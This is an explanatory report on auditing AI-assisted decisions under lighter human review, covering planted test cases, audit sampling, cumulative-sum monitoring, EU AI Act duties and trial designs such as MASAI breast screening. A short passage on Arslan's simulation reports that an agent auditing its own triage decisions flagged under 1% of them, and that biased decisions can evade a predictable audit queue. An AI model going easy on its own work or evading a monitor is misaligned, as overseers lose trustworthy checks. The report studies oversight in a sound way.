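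- *Reviewers may recognise them.* Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.
- *They don't measure needless changes.* A reviewer who rejected every AI output would catch every planted error. The organisation should also plant cases in which the AI is known to be right.
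- *They make errors more common.* This can improve attention by countering the low-prevalence effect, but the catch rate may fall again if the planting stops. If the Danish screening programme planted cancers in 2.9% of its low-risk examinations, radiologists would see them about 110 times as often as they do now.

Planted cases can also put real cases at risk, because screeners who report a threat and learn that it wasn't planted may assume that the bag is safe. The organisation should treat every such report as a possible real error, and make sure that a planted case can never lead to a letter, a payment or a treatment.

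### Audits queue too

Audits take reviewers away from other work. Having two more radiologists read 3,000 of the Danish programme's single-read examinations would take 100 to 300 hours, or about 15% of the time that single reading saved in the first eleven months. Audits are easy to postpone when the queue grows because no patient or claimant is waiting for them.

Arslan (2026) simulated an overloaded audit queue in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*. AI agents allocated scarce hospital beds after a disaster, and other AI agents audited their decisions. The simulated patients came in pairs that were identical except for one characteristic, such as nationality or religion. If paired patients had different outcomes, the decision was biased. In some runs the auditors could review every decision, and in others they could review only one per time step.

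| Share of biased decisions | Enough capacity | Overloaded, in order of arrival | Overloaded, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 100% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Caught, among those audited | 81.6% | 85.7% | about 86% |
| **Caught overall** | **81.6%** | **56.2%** | **79.2%** |

Overload made little difference to how well auditors recognised bias in the decisions they reviewed, but they never reached a third of the biased ones. Arslan then reordered the queue so that auditors first saw refusals and decisions whose explanation mentioned a protected characteristic, such as religion. This raised the share of biased decisions reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7% with the same capacity (p = 0.028). The overall catch rate also rose, but that increase could be chance (p = 0.092). The percentages appear to come from small samples, with 32 biased decisions in the original order and 24 in the new one.

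The finding about judgement probably doesn't carry over to people. The auditors were copies of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't get tired, and the overload limited how many cases they reviewed but not how long they had for each. Earlier research on human auditors under time pressure had led Arslan to expect judgement to get worse. The fall in coverage is more likely to apply elsewhere, since any audit team with too many cases has to leave some out or check them less thoroughly. The study has not been peer reviewed.

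The simulation also offers some support for using a separate auditor. An agent that audited its own decisions flagged fewer than 1% of them, whereas separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule they were checking.

An organisation should report how many of its planned audits were finished. Suppose it draws 500 cases, finishes auditing 400, and finds eight misses. The miss rate is 2% among the finished audits, but the rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%, depending on how many of the other 100 cases were misses. If auditors put off the most complicated cases, 2% is probably too low. Drawing 400 cases and finishing them all would be better, because it avoids this uncertainty.

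Auditing too little can also increase the total workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates a rule that lets transactions skip human review only after audits have provided enough evidence that this is safe. On one dataset, people had to review 27.0% of all transactions when 5% of the automated cases were audited. With a 10% audit rate, the total fell to 23.2% because the evidence arrived sooner. It then rose to 29.5% and 37.6% with audit rates of 20% and 30%, as audits became the main source of review work. On two other datasets, low audit rates produced so little evidence that nearly all transactions stayed in human review. The best audit rate therefore depends on the data.

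### Why some audits must stay random

Auditing the riskiest cases first finds more errors per hour, but an organisation that audits only those cases learns nothing about errors in cases wrongly scored as safe.

Suppose the 440 misses in the earlier example include 210 among the 7,000 cases with the highest risk scores and 230 among the other 63,000. An audit of 1,000 high-risk cases would find about 30 misses, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. But auditing only high-risk cases would not reveal that more than half of all misses were among the other 63,000. If a change to the AI doubled the misses in that group, the audits would not detect the increase.

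Arslan's rule has a similar weakness. If an agent unfairly favoured a patient without mentioning a protected characteristic, the decision would go to the back of the queue. People can also get around a predictable rule once they learn it.

The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation can do both by giving every case some chance of selection and risky cases a higher one. It then weights each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection. A miss in a case with a 10% chance of selection counts as 10 misses, and a miss in a case with a 1% chance counts as 100.

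The EDPS also wants organisations to use audit findings to improve their systems. This is another reason to audit some cases at random, because an organisation that updates its risk score using only audits of high-risk cases cannot correct the score's mistakes about cases it rated as safe. The organisation can publish its sampling method without revealing which cases it will choose.

### Monitoring with a cumulative sum chart

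An annual audit might not reveal a problem until many months after it began. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates a running score after each audited case. The score rises with each miss, falls slightly with each case that has no miss, and never goes below zero. When the score reaches a chosen level, it sets off an alarm.

The organisation first chooses an acceptable miss rate, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. This is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, much like the choice of a non-inferiority margin in a trial. With an acceptable rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate of 1.5%, the changes in the score are:

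- **after a miss:** ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln(0.015/0.005) = +1.10
- **after a clean audit:** ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) = ln(0.985/0.995) = −0.01

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A miss is three times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable rate, so it adds a lot to the score. A clean audit is only about 1% less likely at the unacceptable rate, so about 109 clean audits cancel one miss. The score tends to rise if the true miss rate is above about 0.9% and to fall back to zero if it is below that.

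Suppose the alarm level is 3. The first miss raises the score from 0 to 1.10, and 50 clean audits lower it to 0.59. A second miss raises it to 1.69, and 40 clean audits lower it to 1.29. After a third miss and 30 more clean audits, the score is 2.08. The fourth miss, on the 124th audit, raises it to 3.18 and sets off the alarm.

A low alarm level detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. The figures below are approximate averages for the miss rates in this example. The organisation can calculate them in advance or estimate them by simulating thousands of audit sequences at each miss rate.

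| Alarm level | Audits between false alarms, if the miss rate is 0.5% | Audits until an alarm, if the miss rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 220 |
| 3 | 5,200 | 370 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 520 |

An organisation that audits 250 cases a month would have a false alarm about every six months at level 2, and would typically detect the unacceptable rate after about four weeks. The corresponding figures are about 21 months and six weeks at level 3, and about five years and nine weeks at level 4. If missed errors can kill people, a false alarm every six months may be acceptable in order to detect a problem five weeks earlier than at level 4. If each alarm causes long delays for thousands of patients, level 4 might be better.

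The organisation needs separate charts for peak and quiet times. In the stratified example, the overall miss rate was 0.63%, and at that rate a combined chart's score would usually drift back towards zero. A chart for peak cases alone, where the miss rate was 2%, would probably reach level 3 in under 370 audits. The charts should also count only misses that a third person has confirmed. Otherwise, auditors who wrongly object to 0.5% of correct cases could double the apparent miss rate and cause many more false alarms.

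### What an alarm should trigger

Before starting light review, an organisation should decide how it will respond to an alarm. Otherwise, managers under workload pressure will be tempted to explain the alarm away. The person who can order fuller review shouldn't be the one responsible for keeping the queue short. A single miss that causes a death or serious injury should also start an investigation, whatever the score on the chart.

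The first response is to restore full review for the cases that triggered the alarm. In the stratified example, restoring it for all 70,000 cases would lengthen the queue considerably. Restoring it only for the 10,000 peak cases would cover an estimated 200 of the 440 misses with about a seventh of the extra work. The organisation can return to light review after a preset number of audited cases with no misses. Ruling out a miss rate of 1%, for example, would take 300 such cases.

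Reviewers have the least time for full review when the workload peaks, so the organisation may also have to accept fewer cases for a while. A hospital can move routine scans to quieter days, though it can't postpone emergencies. An organisation that lets anyone submit work can limit the number of submissions. Naito mentions an online archive of research papers that in 2026 began limiting each person to two submissions a month.

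Naito also calculates that hiring reviewers may not be enough. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. Both calculations assume steady growth, which may not continue. Slowing intake to reduce growth also makes people wait somewhere else.

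**Tracing past cases.** Some people will already have received a wrong decision by the time of the alarm. The last time the score was zero is a good estimate of when the problem began. In the example with four misses, that was 124 audits before the alarm, or about two weeks at 250 audits a month. An organisation with 70,000 lightly reviewed cases a year would have handled about 2,900 of them in that time. If the miss rate was 1.5%, roughly 43 of those cases contain an error that the organisation could still correct. The problem may have started earlier, so the organisation should go further back if it keeps finding misses at the same rate.

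If the review log shows that the misses share a version of the AI, a type of case or a time of day, the organisation can search similar cases first. The misses may also share a reviewer, but the EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats for problems in the system. If one reviewer missed four errors on a day with twice the usual queue, shortening the queue would probably help more than retraining her.

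### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for police, migration and border control.

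According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An alarm from an audit might give them such a reason. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or an acceptable miss rate, and neither explicitly requires random audits.

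These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Systems already in use by the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

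Article 26 also requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening. These logs may also lack some of the entries in a full review log, such as queue length and active minutes.

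## Comparing lighter review with fuller review

An audit shows how many errors got past light review, but not how many people ended up worse off than they would have been under full review. To find that out, an organisation has to compare what happened to similar people under both kinds of review.

### Separating lighter review from load

Lighter review and a heavy workload can each cause harm, so a study has to separate their effects. The invented figures below include everyone harmed by a missed error or a delay.

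| Harms per 1,000 cases | Full review | Light review | Effect of lighter review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Busy periods | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| **Effect of load** | **+2** | **+5.5** | |

A study run in quiet months would find that lighter review harms one extra person in 2,000. If the organisation then used lighter review mainly in busy periods, lighter review would do eight times as much harm as the study predicted. This mistake is easy to make because staff have the most time to run a study in quiet months.

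It is just as easy to overstate the effect of lighter review. Suppose reviewers check everything fully on quiet days and lightly on busy ones. Harms rise from 4 per 1,000 decisions on quiet days to 10 on busy days, but 2 of the 6 extra harms would have happened even under full review. Lighter review caused the other 4, so attributing all 6 to it overstates its effect by half.

A good study therefore includes light and full review in both quiet and busy periods, and reports the two periods separately.

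### Randomising cases

The most direct design randomly assigns each case to light or full review. The MASAI trial randomised women this way. With enough cases, both groups contain about the same mix of easy and difficult ones, even if nobody recorded what made them difficult. Randomising separately in quiet and busy hours provides cases for all four cells of the table, with light and full review at each workload.

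The analyst should compare the groups as the computer assigned them. If a radiologist asks a colleague to look at a worrying scan from the light group, that scan still belongs to the light group. Moving it to the full group would shift a difficult case from one group to the other and make the comparison unfair.

Random assignment can even help to estimate what would happen with no human review at all. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a judge deciding alone, a judge who saw an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone, although the algorithm never decided a case. They could do this because they knew what it would have recommended in every hearing. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives these counts for the 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

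| | Algorithm recommended a signature bond | Algorithm recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the algorithm agreed in 659 hearings, so replacing the judge with the algorithm would not have changed those decisions. In 195 hearings, only the algorithm recommended cash bail. The researchers know how those people behaved on a signature bond, so they can count how often cash bail would have been unnecessary. They can't do the same for the 89 people from whom only the judge required cash, because nobody knows how those people would have behaved without it.

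The solution is to calculate the difference in error rates between the algorithm and the judge twice, assuming first that all 89 would have behaved well and then that none would. The true difference lies between the two results. With these counts alone, that range is 19 percentage points wide (2 × 89 / 943). Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by also using the hearings in which the judge did see the recommendation.

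The researchers conclude that the algorithm alone made worse decisions than the judge, in particular because it would have required cash bail unnecessarily from more people. A large language model also did worse than the judge. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm from 69.9% to 75.5% of hearings but didn't reduce the share of wrong decisions. These results come from the first 12 months of a 30-month experiment, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method, not as final findings.

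An agency could use the same approach before it stops checking some AI decisions. The range will be narrow if reviewers seldom overrule the AI in ways that hide the outcome. The agency would also have to say how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful approval, since the best system can depend on that ratio.

### When cases share a queue

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that showing a recommendation in one hearing doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Under workload pressure, whether one case gets light or full review usually does affect decisions in others (statisticians call this interference), because all the cases compete for the same reviewers.

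Delay can reverse the result of a trial when the harm it causes depends on how many cases get full review. In this invented example, missed errors harm 4 people per 1,000 under full review and 6 under light review. Delay harms nobody if every case gets light review, 1 person per 1,000 if half the cases get full review, and 3 per 1,000 if they all do.

| Harms per 1,000 cases (missed errors + delay) | Full review | Light review |
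|---|---|---|
| Trial with half of the cases in each group | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Every case gets the same review | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

In the trial, full review results in 2 fewer harms per 1,000 people than light review. But if the organisation gave everyone full review, it would harm 1 more person per 1,000 than if it gave everyone light review. The trial correctly measures the difference in missed errors but can't measure the difference in delay, because both groups wait in the same queue.

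Interference can make light review look too dangerous in another way. If reviewers spend so long on the fully reviewed cases that they rush the others, the lightly reviewed cases get a hastier check than they would if every case were reviewed lightly.

Wang and Baiocchi point out that cases can also compete for other scarce resources, such as laboratory tests or intensive care beds. They suggest randomising whole groups of decision-makers, where the groups are unlikely to affect one another. Each group works as a small, separate version of the organisation.

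Economists who study job-search programmes randomly vary the share of people who get help in each local labour market. A health service could similarly choose hospitals at random to give full review to either 20% or 80% of scans. If the lightly reviewed patients do worse in the hospitals with more full review, the queue created by those reviews is probably harming them.

### Randomising days, teams or starting dates

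A single hospital can randomly assign each day to either full or light review of all scans. Any delay that full review causes then falls mostly on full-review days, so it counts as an effect of full review.

Switching between full and lighter review from day to day can distort the comparison, because scans left over from a full-review day are still waiting the next morning. If that is a light-review day, their delay is wrongly attributed to lighter review. Using blocks of one or two weeks and excluding the first few days of each block from the analysis reduces this problem. Staff who know the schedule may also hold back a difficult scan until a full-review day, so they should learn the rule for each block as late as possible.

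Randomising teams or hospitals avoids the problem of leftover queues, as long as they don't share staff or patients. But there are usually few teams or hospitals to randomise, and they differ from one another. Twenty hospitals with 5,000 cases each give much less information than 100,000 separately randomised cases, because anything unusual about one hospital affects all of its results. Pairing hospitals with similar workloads before randomising reduces the effect of these differences.

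In a staged roll-out, all teams start with full review and switch to lighter review in a random order. This suits an organisation that has already decided to change but can't retrain everyone at once. Each month, the analyst compares the teams that have switched with those that haven't. The comparison fails if managers let the most overloaded teams switch first, and it is hard near the end, when few teams still do full review. An analyst who only compares each team's results before and after its switch also risks blaming lighter review for the effects of a queue that was growing in every team.

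A staged roll-out also needs care because some teams will have done light review for a year when others have just started. If people's checking gets worse over time, an average across teams is hard to interpret.

### Reviewers who adapt to the study

How people respond to an AI system may depend on how often they see it. This is a problem for experiments that randomise cases, because every reviewer then works with a mix of conditions that won't exist once the experiment ends.

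Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. They consider three ways her response might change. She may follow the recommendations more if she sees them often, because she wants to decide consistently. She may follow them less if they label more people as high-risk than she can act on, or if she has seen them turn out wrong.

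For the effect of seeing recommendations often, they use a simple formula. When the judge and the algorithm disagree, her chance of following it is:

**b + a × share of her earlier cases with a recommendation**

Suppose *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4, and the algorithm is harsher than the judge in 20% of cases and never more lenient. If she sees recommendations in half of her cases, she follows 50% of those she disagrees with, so seeing one changes her decision 10% of the time. If she sees them in every case, she follows 70%, and the effect is 14%. The experiment would therefore understate the effect of full adoption by 4 percentage points. If she instead responds less as she sees more high-risk labels, the experiment would overstate the effect.

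Lighter review could cause a similar distortion. A radiologist who reads half of her scans with a colleague may keep her careful habits when she reads the others alone, but those habits may fade once she reads nearly everything alone. A trial that randomised scans would then underestimate the harm of routine single reading.

Raji and Liu tested their models by simulating several judges using data from the Wisconsin bail experiment, which involved only one real judge. Changing how they divided the recommendations among the simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the researchers assumed how the judges would behave, these results show how large the problem could be, but not that real judges behave this way. The original experimenters had found no significant sign that one case affected the next.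 Raji and Liu reply that the experimenters tested for effects of case order, and that this test couldn't detect a habit formed by the overall share of cases with a recommendation.

Wang and Baiocchi's model shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to such habits. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and people who always use it become 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. Their accuracy rises by 8 points, since they gain 9 points where the algorithm is right and lose 1 where it is wrong. But they also become 10 points more likely to accept a wrong output, so their catch rate falls. An experiment that shows the algorithm in a random half of cases eventually captures only 4 points of the 8-point gain in accuracy.

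Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these changes with a design in which some people always use the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop. Comparing recent starters with long-term users shows how habits develop. Comparing people who have just stopped with those who never used it shows whether people have lost skill. An organisation could vary when light review starts and ends in the same way.

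In the simulations with the 10-point habit above, the design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases did. With a 20-point habit, about 175 were enough. A hospital with 20 radiologists would probably get a better overall estimate by randomising cases and accepting some bias, though it would learn little about how the radiologists' habits change.

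Most existing trials could not have detected such changes. In the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median participant made 28 decisions, and three quarters of the trials took place in artificial settings. They used an AI search tool and one human reviewer to find the trials, so they may have missed some.

### An experiment in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, measured actual harm to children reported to a child-protection agency that couldn't visit every family. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families. Most of the others never hear from the agency, so a brief discussion is the only review their cases get.

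In the experiment, workers in some of these discussions had an algorithm's risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It doesn't take the new allegation into account. The workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, and they were free to ignore the score.

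Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer in the Colorado study randomly assigned households to have a score available or not. The study covered 4,681 children. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again. This avoided a problem in a similar trial elsewhere, which randomised teams and days, so families who came back got a new draw each time and became more likely to have had a score at some point. In Colorado, the notes show that workers looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

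Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records instead of the agency's own records. They started 30 days after each child entered the study because an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination. Their harm index combines six measures: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and confirmed maltreatment. Each measure has equal weight so that common events don't outweigh rare ones.

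**Results.** The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the others. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the evidence for this fall is weaker (p = 0.068). The share of children in the most harmed 1% of the whole sample fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, or by about 20 children.

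These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, and they hadn't planned to look at the most harmed 1%. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, the weakest with p = 0.10. Children whose team tried to see a score but couldn't because of a temporary fault fared no better than the control group, which also supports the results.

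The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when a score was available. They did not investigate more families, or more of those with high scores. With a score, later harm was lower among children the teams decided not to investigate, and workers found existing injuries in about 11% of the cases they did investigate, compared with 6% without one.

Nearly all of the benefit came from complex cases, which Grimon and Mills identified in three ways:

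| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Change in harm index, other cases | Change in harm index, complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Discussion took at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment | 16% | 0.00 | −0.32 |

They attribute this to the score summarising a long family history, which let workers focus on what had changed. The discussion notes fit this explanation, because teams with a score more often mentioned who else was in the family and whether a concern was old or new. In a simple case, workers may have been able to do this without help. Any score, high or low, may also have worked partly as a reminder to think about family history.

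Another reason for the pattern is that children in complex cases came to more harm without the algorithm, so there was more harm to prevent. The first two signs come from the discussion, which the score could have influenced, although neither sign became more or less common. The hospital visits are better evidence because they happened before the team met. The 16% of children who had such a visit could account for the whole average effect (0.16 × 0.32 = 0.05).

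A comparison of lighter and fuller review could easily miss an effect like this. If most of the harm from lighter review occurs in one in six cases, the average harm across all cases will be small, and a pilot limited to simple cases may find none.

**Interference.** The same workers handled families with and without scores. If better decisions about one group had used up investigations that the other group needed, families without scores should have done worse on days when many other families had scores. Grimon and Mills found no significant sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Workers may also have learned from the scores and applied what they learned to all families, which would make the measured benefit too small.

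The experiment randomised access to an algorithm, not the amount of review. It therefore shows that better triage may reduce harm with the same number of investigations, but it does not measure how much harm a briefer discussion would cause. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams that had its scores did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

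### When nobody can randomise

Where a triage score decides who gets light review, evaluators can compare harm in cases just above and just below the cut-off, since those cases should otherwise be similar. A sudden jump in harm at the cut-off suggests that the type of review caused it. This assumes that nothing else changes at that point and that staff can't adjust the score. For example, a nurse who chooses the triage category herself might move a worrying patient up by one, which would make the patients on either side of the cut-off less comparable.

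The first assumption fails in the Danish screening programme, where a jump at the cut-off would combine the effects of the second reader and the AI's markings. A result at the cut-off is also weak evidence about the cases with the lowest scores, which are usually the safest candidates for light review.

A cut-off can also be a time of day. *Evaluation of a Split Flow Model for the Emergency Department* uses 21,570 patient records from a teaching hospital that separates emergency patients into different streams only during certain hours. Under this system, patients waited 4.6 minutes longer for a room, but the decision about where they would go next came 14.4 minutes sooner. Admissions fell by 5.9%, with no significant change in return visits. This is some evidence that a faster process can be safe. However, if a new shift starts at the same hour, the effects of the two changes are hard to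 separate.

**Before and after, with a comparison group.** An organisation that moves to lighter review can take its own change in harm and subtract the change at a similar organisation that kept full review. In the example at the start of this section, a hospital's harm rises from 4 to 10 per 1,000 when it goes from quiet with full review to busy with light review. If a comparison hospital becomes equally busy but keeps full review, its harm rises from 4 to 6 per 1,000. Subtracting this increase of 2 from the first hospital's increase of 6 gives 4 per 1,000, the correct effect of lighter review in busy periods.

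But if the comparison hospital's queue doesn't grow, its harm doesn't change, and the method attributes all 6 to lighter review. This is likely in practice, because hospitals introduce lighter review in response to growing queues. The analyst should check that both hospitals had similar queues and similar trends in harm for several years before the change, and that their queues grew at a similar rate afterwards.

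Some days are busy for reasons unrelated to the patients, such as several scanners finishing their lists at once. If reviewers check less on those days, the swings in load resemble a natural experiment. The usual method divides the rise in harm by the rise in the share of cases that got light review.

With the same invented figures, suppose 20% of cases get light review in quiet periods and 70% in busy ones. Harm is then 4.1 per 1,000 cases in quiet periods and 8.8 in busy ones. Dividing the difference of 4.7 by the 50-point rise in light review gives 9.4 extra harms per 1,000 lightly reviewed cases, but the true figure is 4 in busy periods and 0.5 in quiet ones.

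The method fails because it assumes that load harms people only through lighter review, when load also delays their care. Chance swings in load are therefore good evidence about the total effect of a busy day but weak evidence about the effect of lighter review alone. One check is whether cases that always get full review also do worse on busy days. If they do, delay or tired staff must explain at least part of the harm. Comparing moderately busy days with quiet ones may also miss most of the danger if harm rises steeply only above a tipping point, as Kuntz and colleagues found in German hospitals.

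### Sending emergency patients to a fast track

Many emergency departments have a fast track, a separate area where staff quickly treat patients with less serious problems. Sending more patients there can relieve a crowded department, but some of them may need a fuller assessment than they get.

Hao, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Emergency Care Efficiency vs. Quality*, used two years of data from two hospital emergency departments to study how congestion affects the decision to send patients to the fast track, and what happens to patients afterwards. They conclude that hospitals have to balance speed against quality, and that choosing the right patients for the fast track is essential. They see promise in classifying patients by how complex their problems are, and in routing rules that change with conditions in the department.

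An invented example shows why it matters which patients go to the fast track. Simple patients have a 0.2% risk of harm in either area. Complex patients have a 2% risk in the main area and a 4% risk in the fast track. When the department is busy, staff become less selective about which patients they send to the fast track.

| Per 1,000 fast-track patients | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex patients | 20 | 150 |
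| All harms | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| **Harms caused by the fast track** | **0.4** | **3.0** |

Harm among fast-track patients rises by almost 5 per 1,000, but the fast track causes only 2.6 of that increase. The rest occurs because complex patients are more likely to be harmed wherever they are treated. A hospital that compared its fast track on quiet and busy days would therefore overestimate the harm the fast track causes. It could still prevent most of that harm by keeping complex patients in the main area, even on busy days. They would then wait longer, and the table doesn't include any harm from the longer wait.

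Researchers at Mayo Clinic Arizona tested a routing rule meant to select patients carefully, using a simple decision tree built from predictions of which patients would eventually need an emergency bed. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* reports that during a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients, the average stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, with no increase in patients returning within 72 hours. The trial compared the department before and after the change, so other changes over those months could have affected the result. The steady return rate is also weak evidence that staff missed no more errors than before.

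## How many cases and how long a follow-up: breast screening

A well-designed comparison may still not show whether lighter review is safe, because few people come to harm under either kind of review. Breast screening shows roughly how many cases and years of follow-up a convincing answer requires, because researchers have completed a large randomised trial and followed participants long enough to count the interval cancers.

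### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

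The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists first looked at the images without the marks, then switched the marks on. They were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group. This made the groups comparable, although the radiologists knew which one they were reading.

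In 2023, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the trial's first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety check on the first 80,000 women. Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the control group. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen from the usual rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. That rule guarded against a large fall but might not have caught a fall to 4. The rate in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000.

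The cut-off largely determined the saving in readings. Since 92% of examinations scored 9 or lower, giving them one reader removed 46% of the initial readings, and discussions of difficult cases reduced the saving to 44.3%. A programme that gave more examinations two readers would save less, so the operator chooses roughly how much work to save. The trial is needed to measure how many cancers are missed because of that choice.

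*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported cancer detection for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancer results. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

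| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading.

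### What "non-inferior" means

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method of review could be more harmful than the old one by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. No trial can prove that the two methods do exactly the same amount of harm. The researchers choose the margin before they see any results. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of harm under the new method to harm under the old one. If the whole interval lies below the margin, they call the new method non-inferior.

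This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference. Suppose a small trial found five interval cancers in each group. The difference would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.29 to 3.45. Such a small trial could not rule out that lighter reading had more than tripled the number of interval cancers.

The MASAI researchers set their margin at 20% more interval cancers. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), they chose it by weighing interval cancers against workload. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The AI group needed about 92,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women. The trial didn't measure reading time, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save nearly a year of one radiologist's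 work.

A programme that barely met the margin would therefore accept up to 35 more women with an interval cancer in return for that year. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how the hospital uses the saved time, so people can reasonably disagree about where to set the margin.

### Rebuilding the confidence interval

Anyone with a calculator can check how much the trial's conclusion depends on a few cases. When harm is rare, the uncertainty in the ratio comes almost entirely from the number of people harmed in each group:

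**standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151**

To get the 95% confidence interval, we divide and multiply the unrounded ratio, 0.879, by e^(1.96 × 0.151), which is 1.346. This gives limits of 0.65 and 1.18, as published. The 100,000 women who stayed free of cancer hardly affect the result. If the trial had included ten times as many women but still had only 175 interval cancers, its estimate would have been no more precise.

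Suppose the trial had found the same total number of interval cancers, but at the same rate in both groups. The ratio would have been 1.0 and the upper limit about 1.35, well outside the margin. The trial would have failed to show that lighter reading was no worse, even though the two groups had done equally well.

MASAI met its margin narrowly, and only because the AI group had noticeably fewer interval cancers, which could be due to the AI or to luck. By the same calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have put the upper limit at about 1.21.

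### How many women it would take

Researchers usually want a trial to have at least an 80% chance of succeeding if the new method really is as good as the old one. This chance is called the trial's power. If the two methods are equally good, the number of harmed people needed in each group is about:

**2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / ln(margin))²**

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The margin is written as a ratio, so a 20% margin is entered as 1.2. The table shows the formula's results at the control group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

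| Largest increase the trial would accept | Extra interval cancers per 100,000 women | Interval cancers needed per group | Women needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 | 95 | 54,000 |
| 30% | 53 | 230 | 130,000 |
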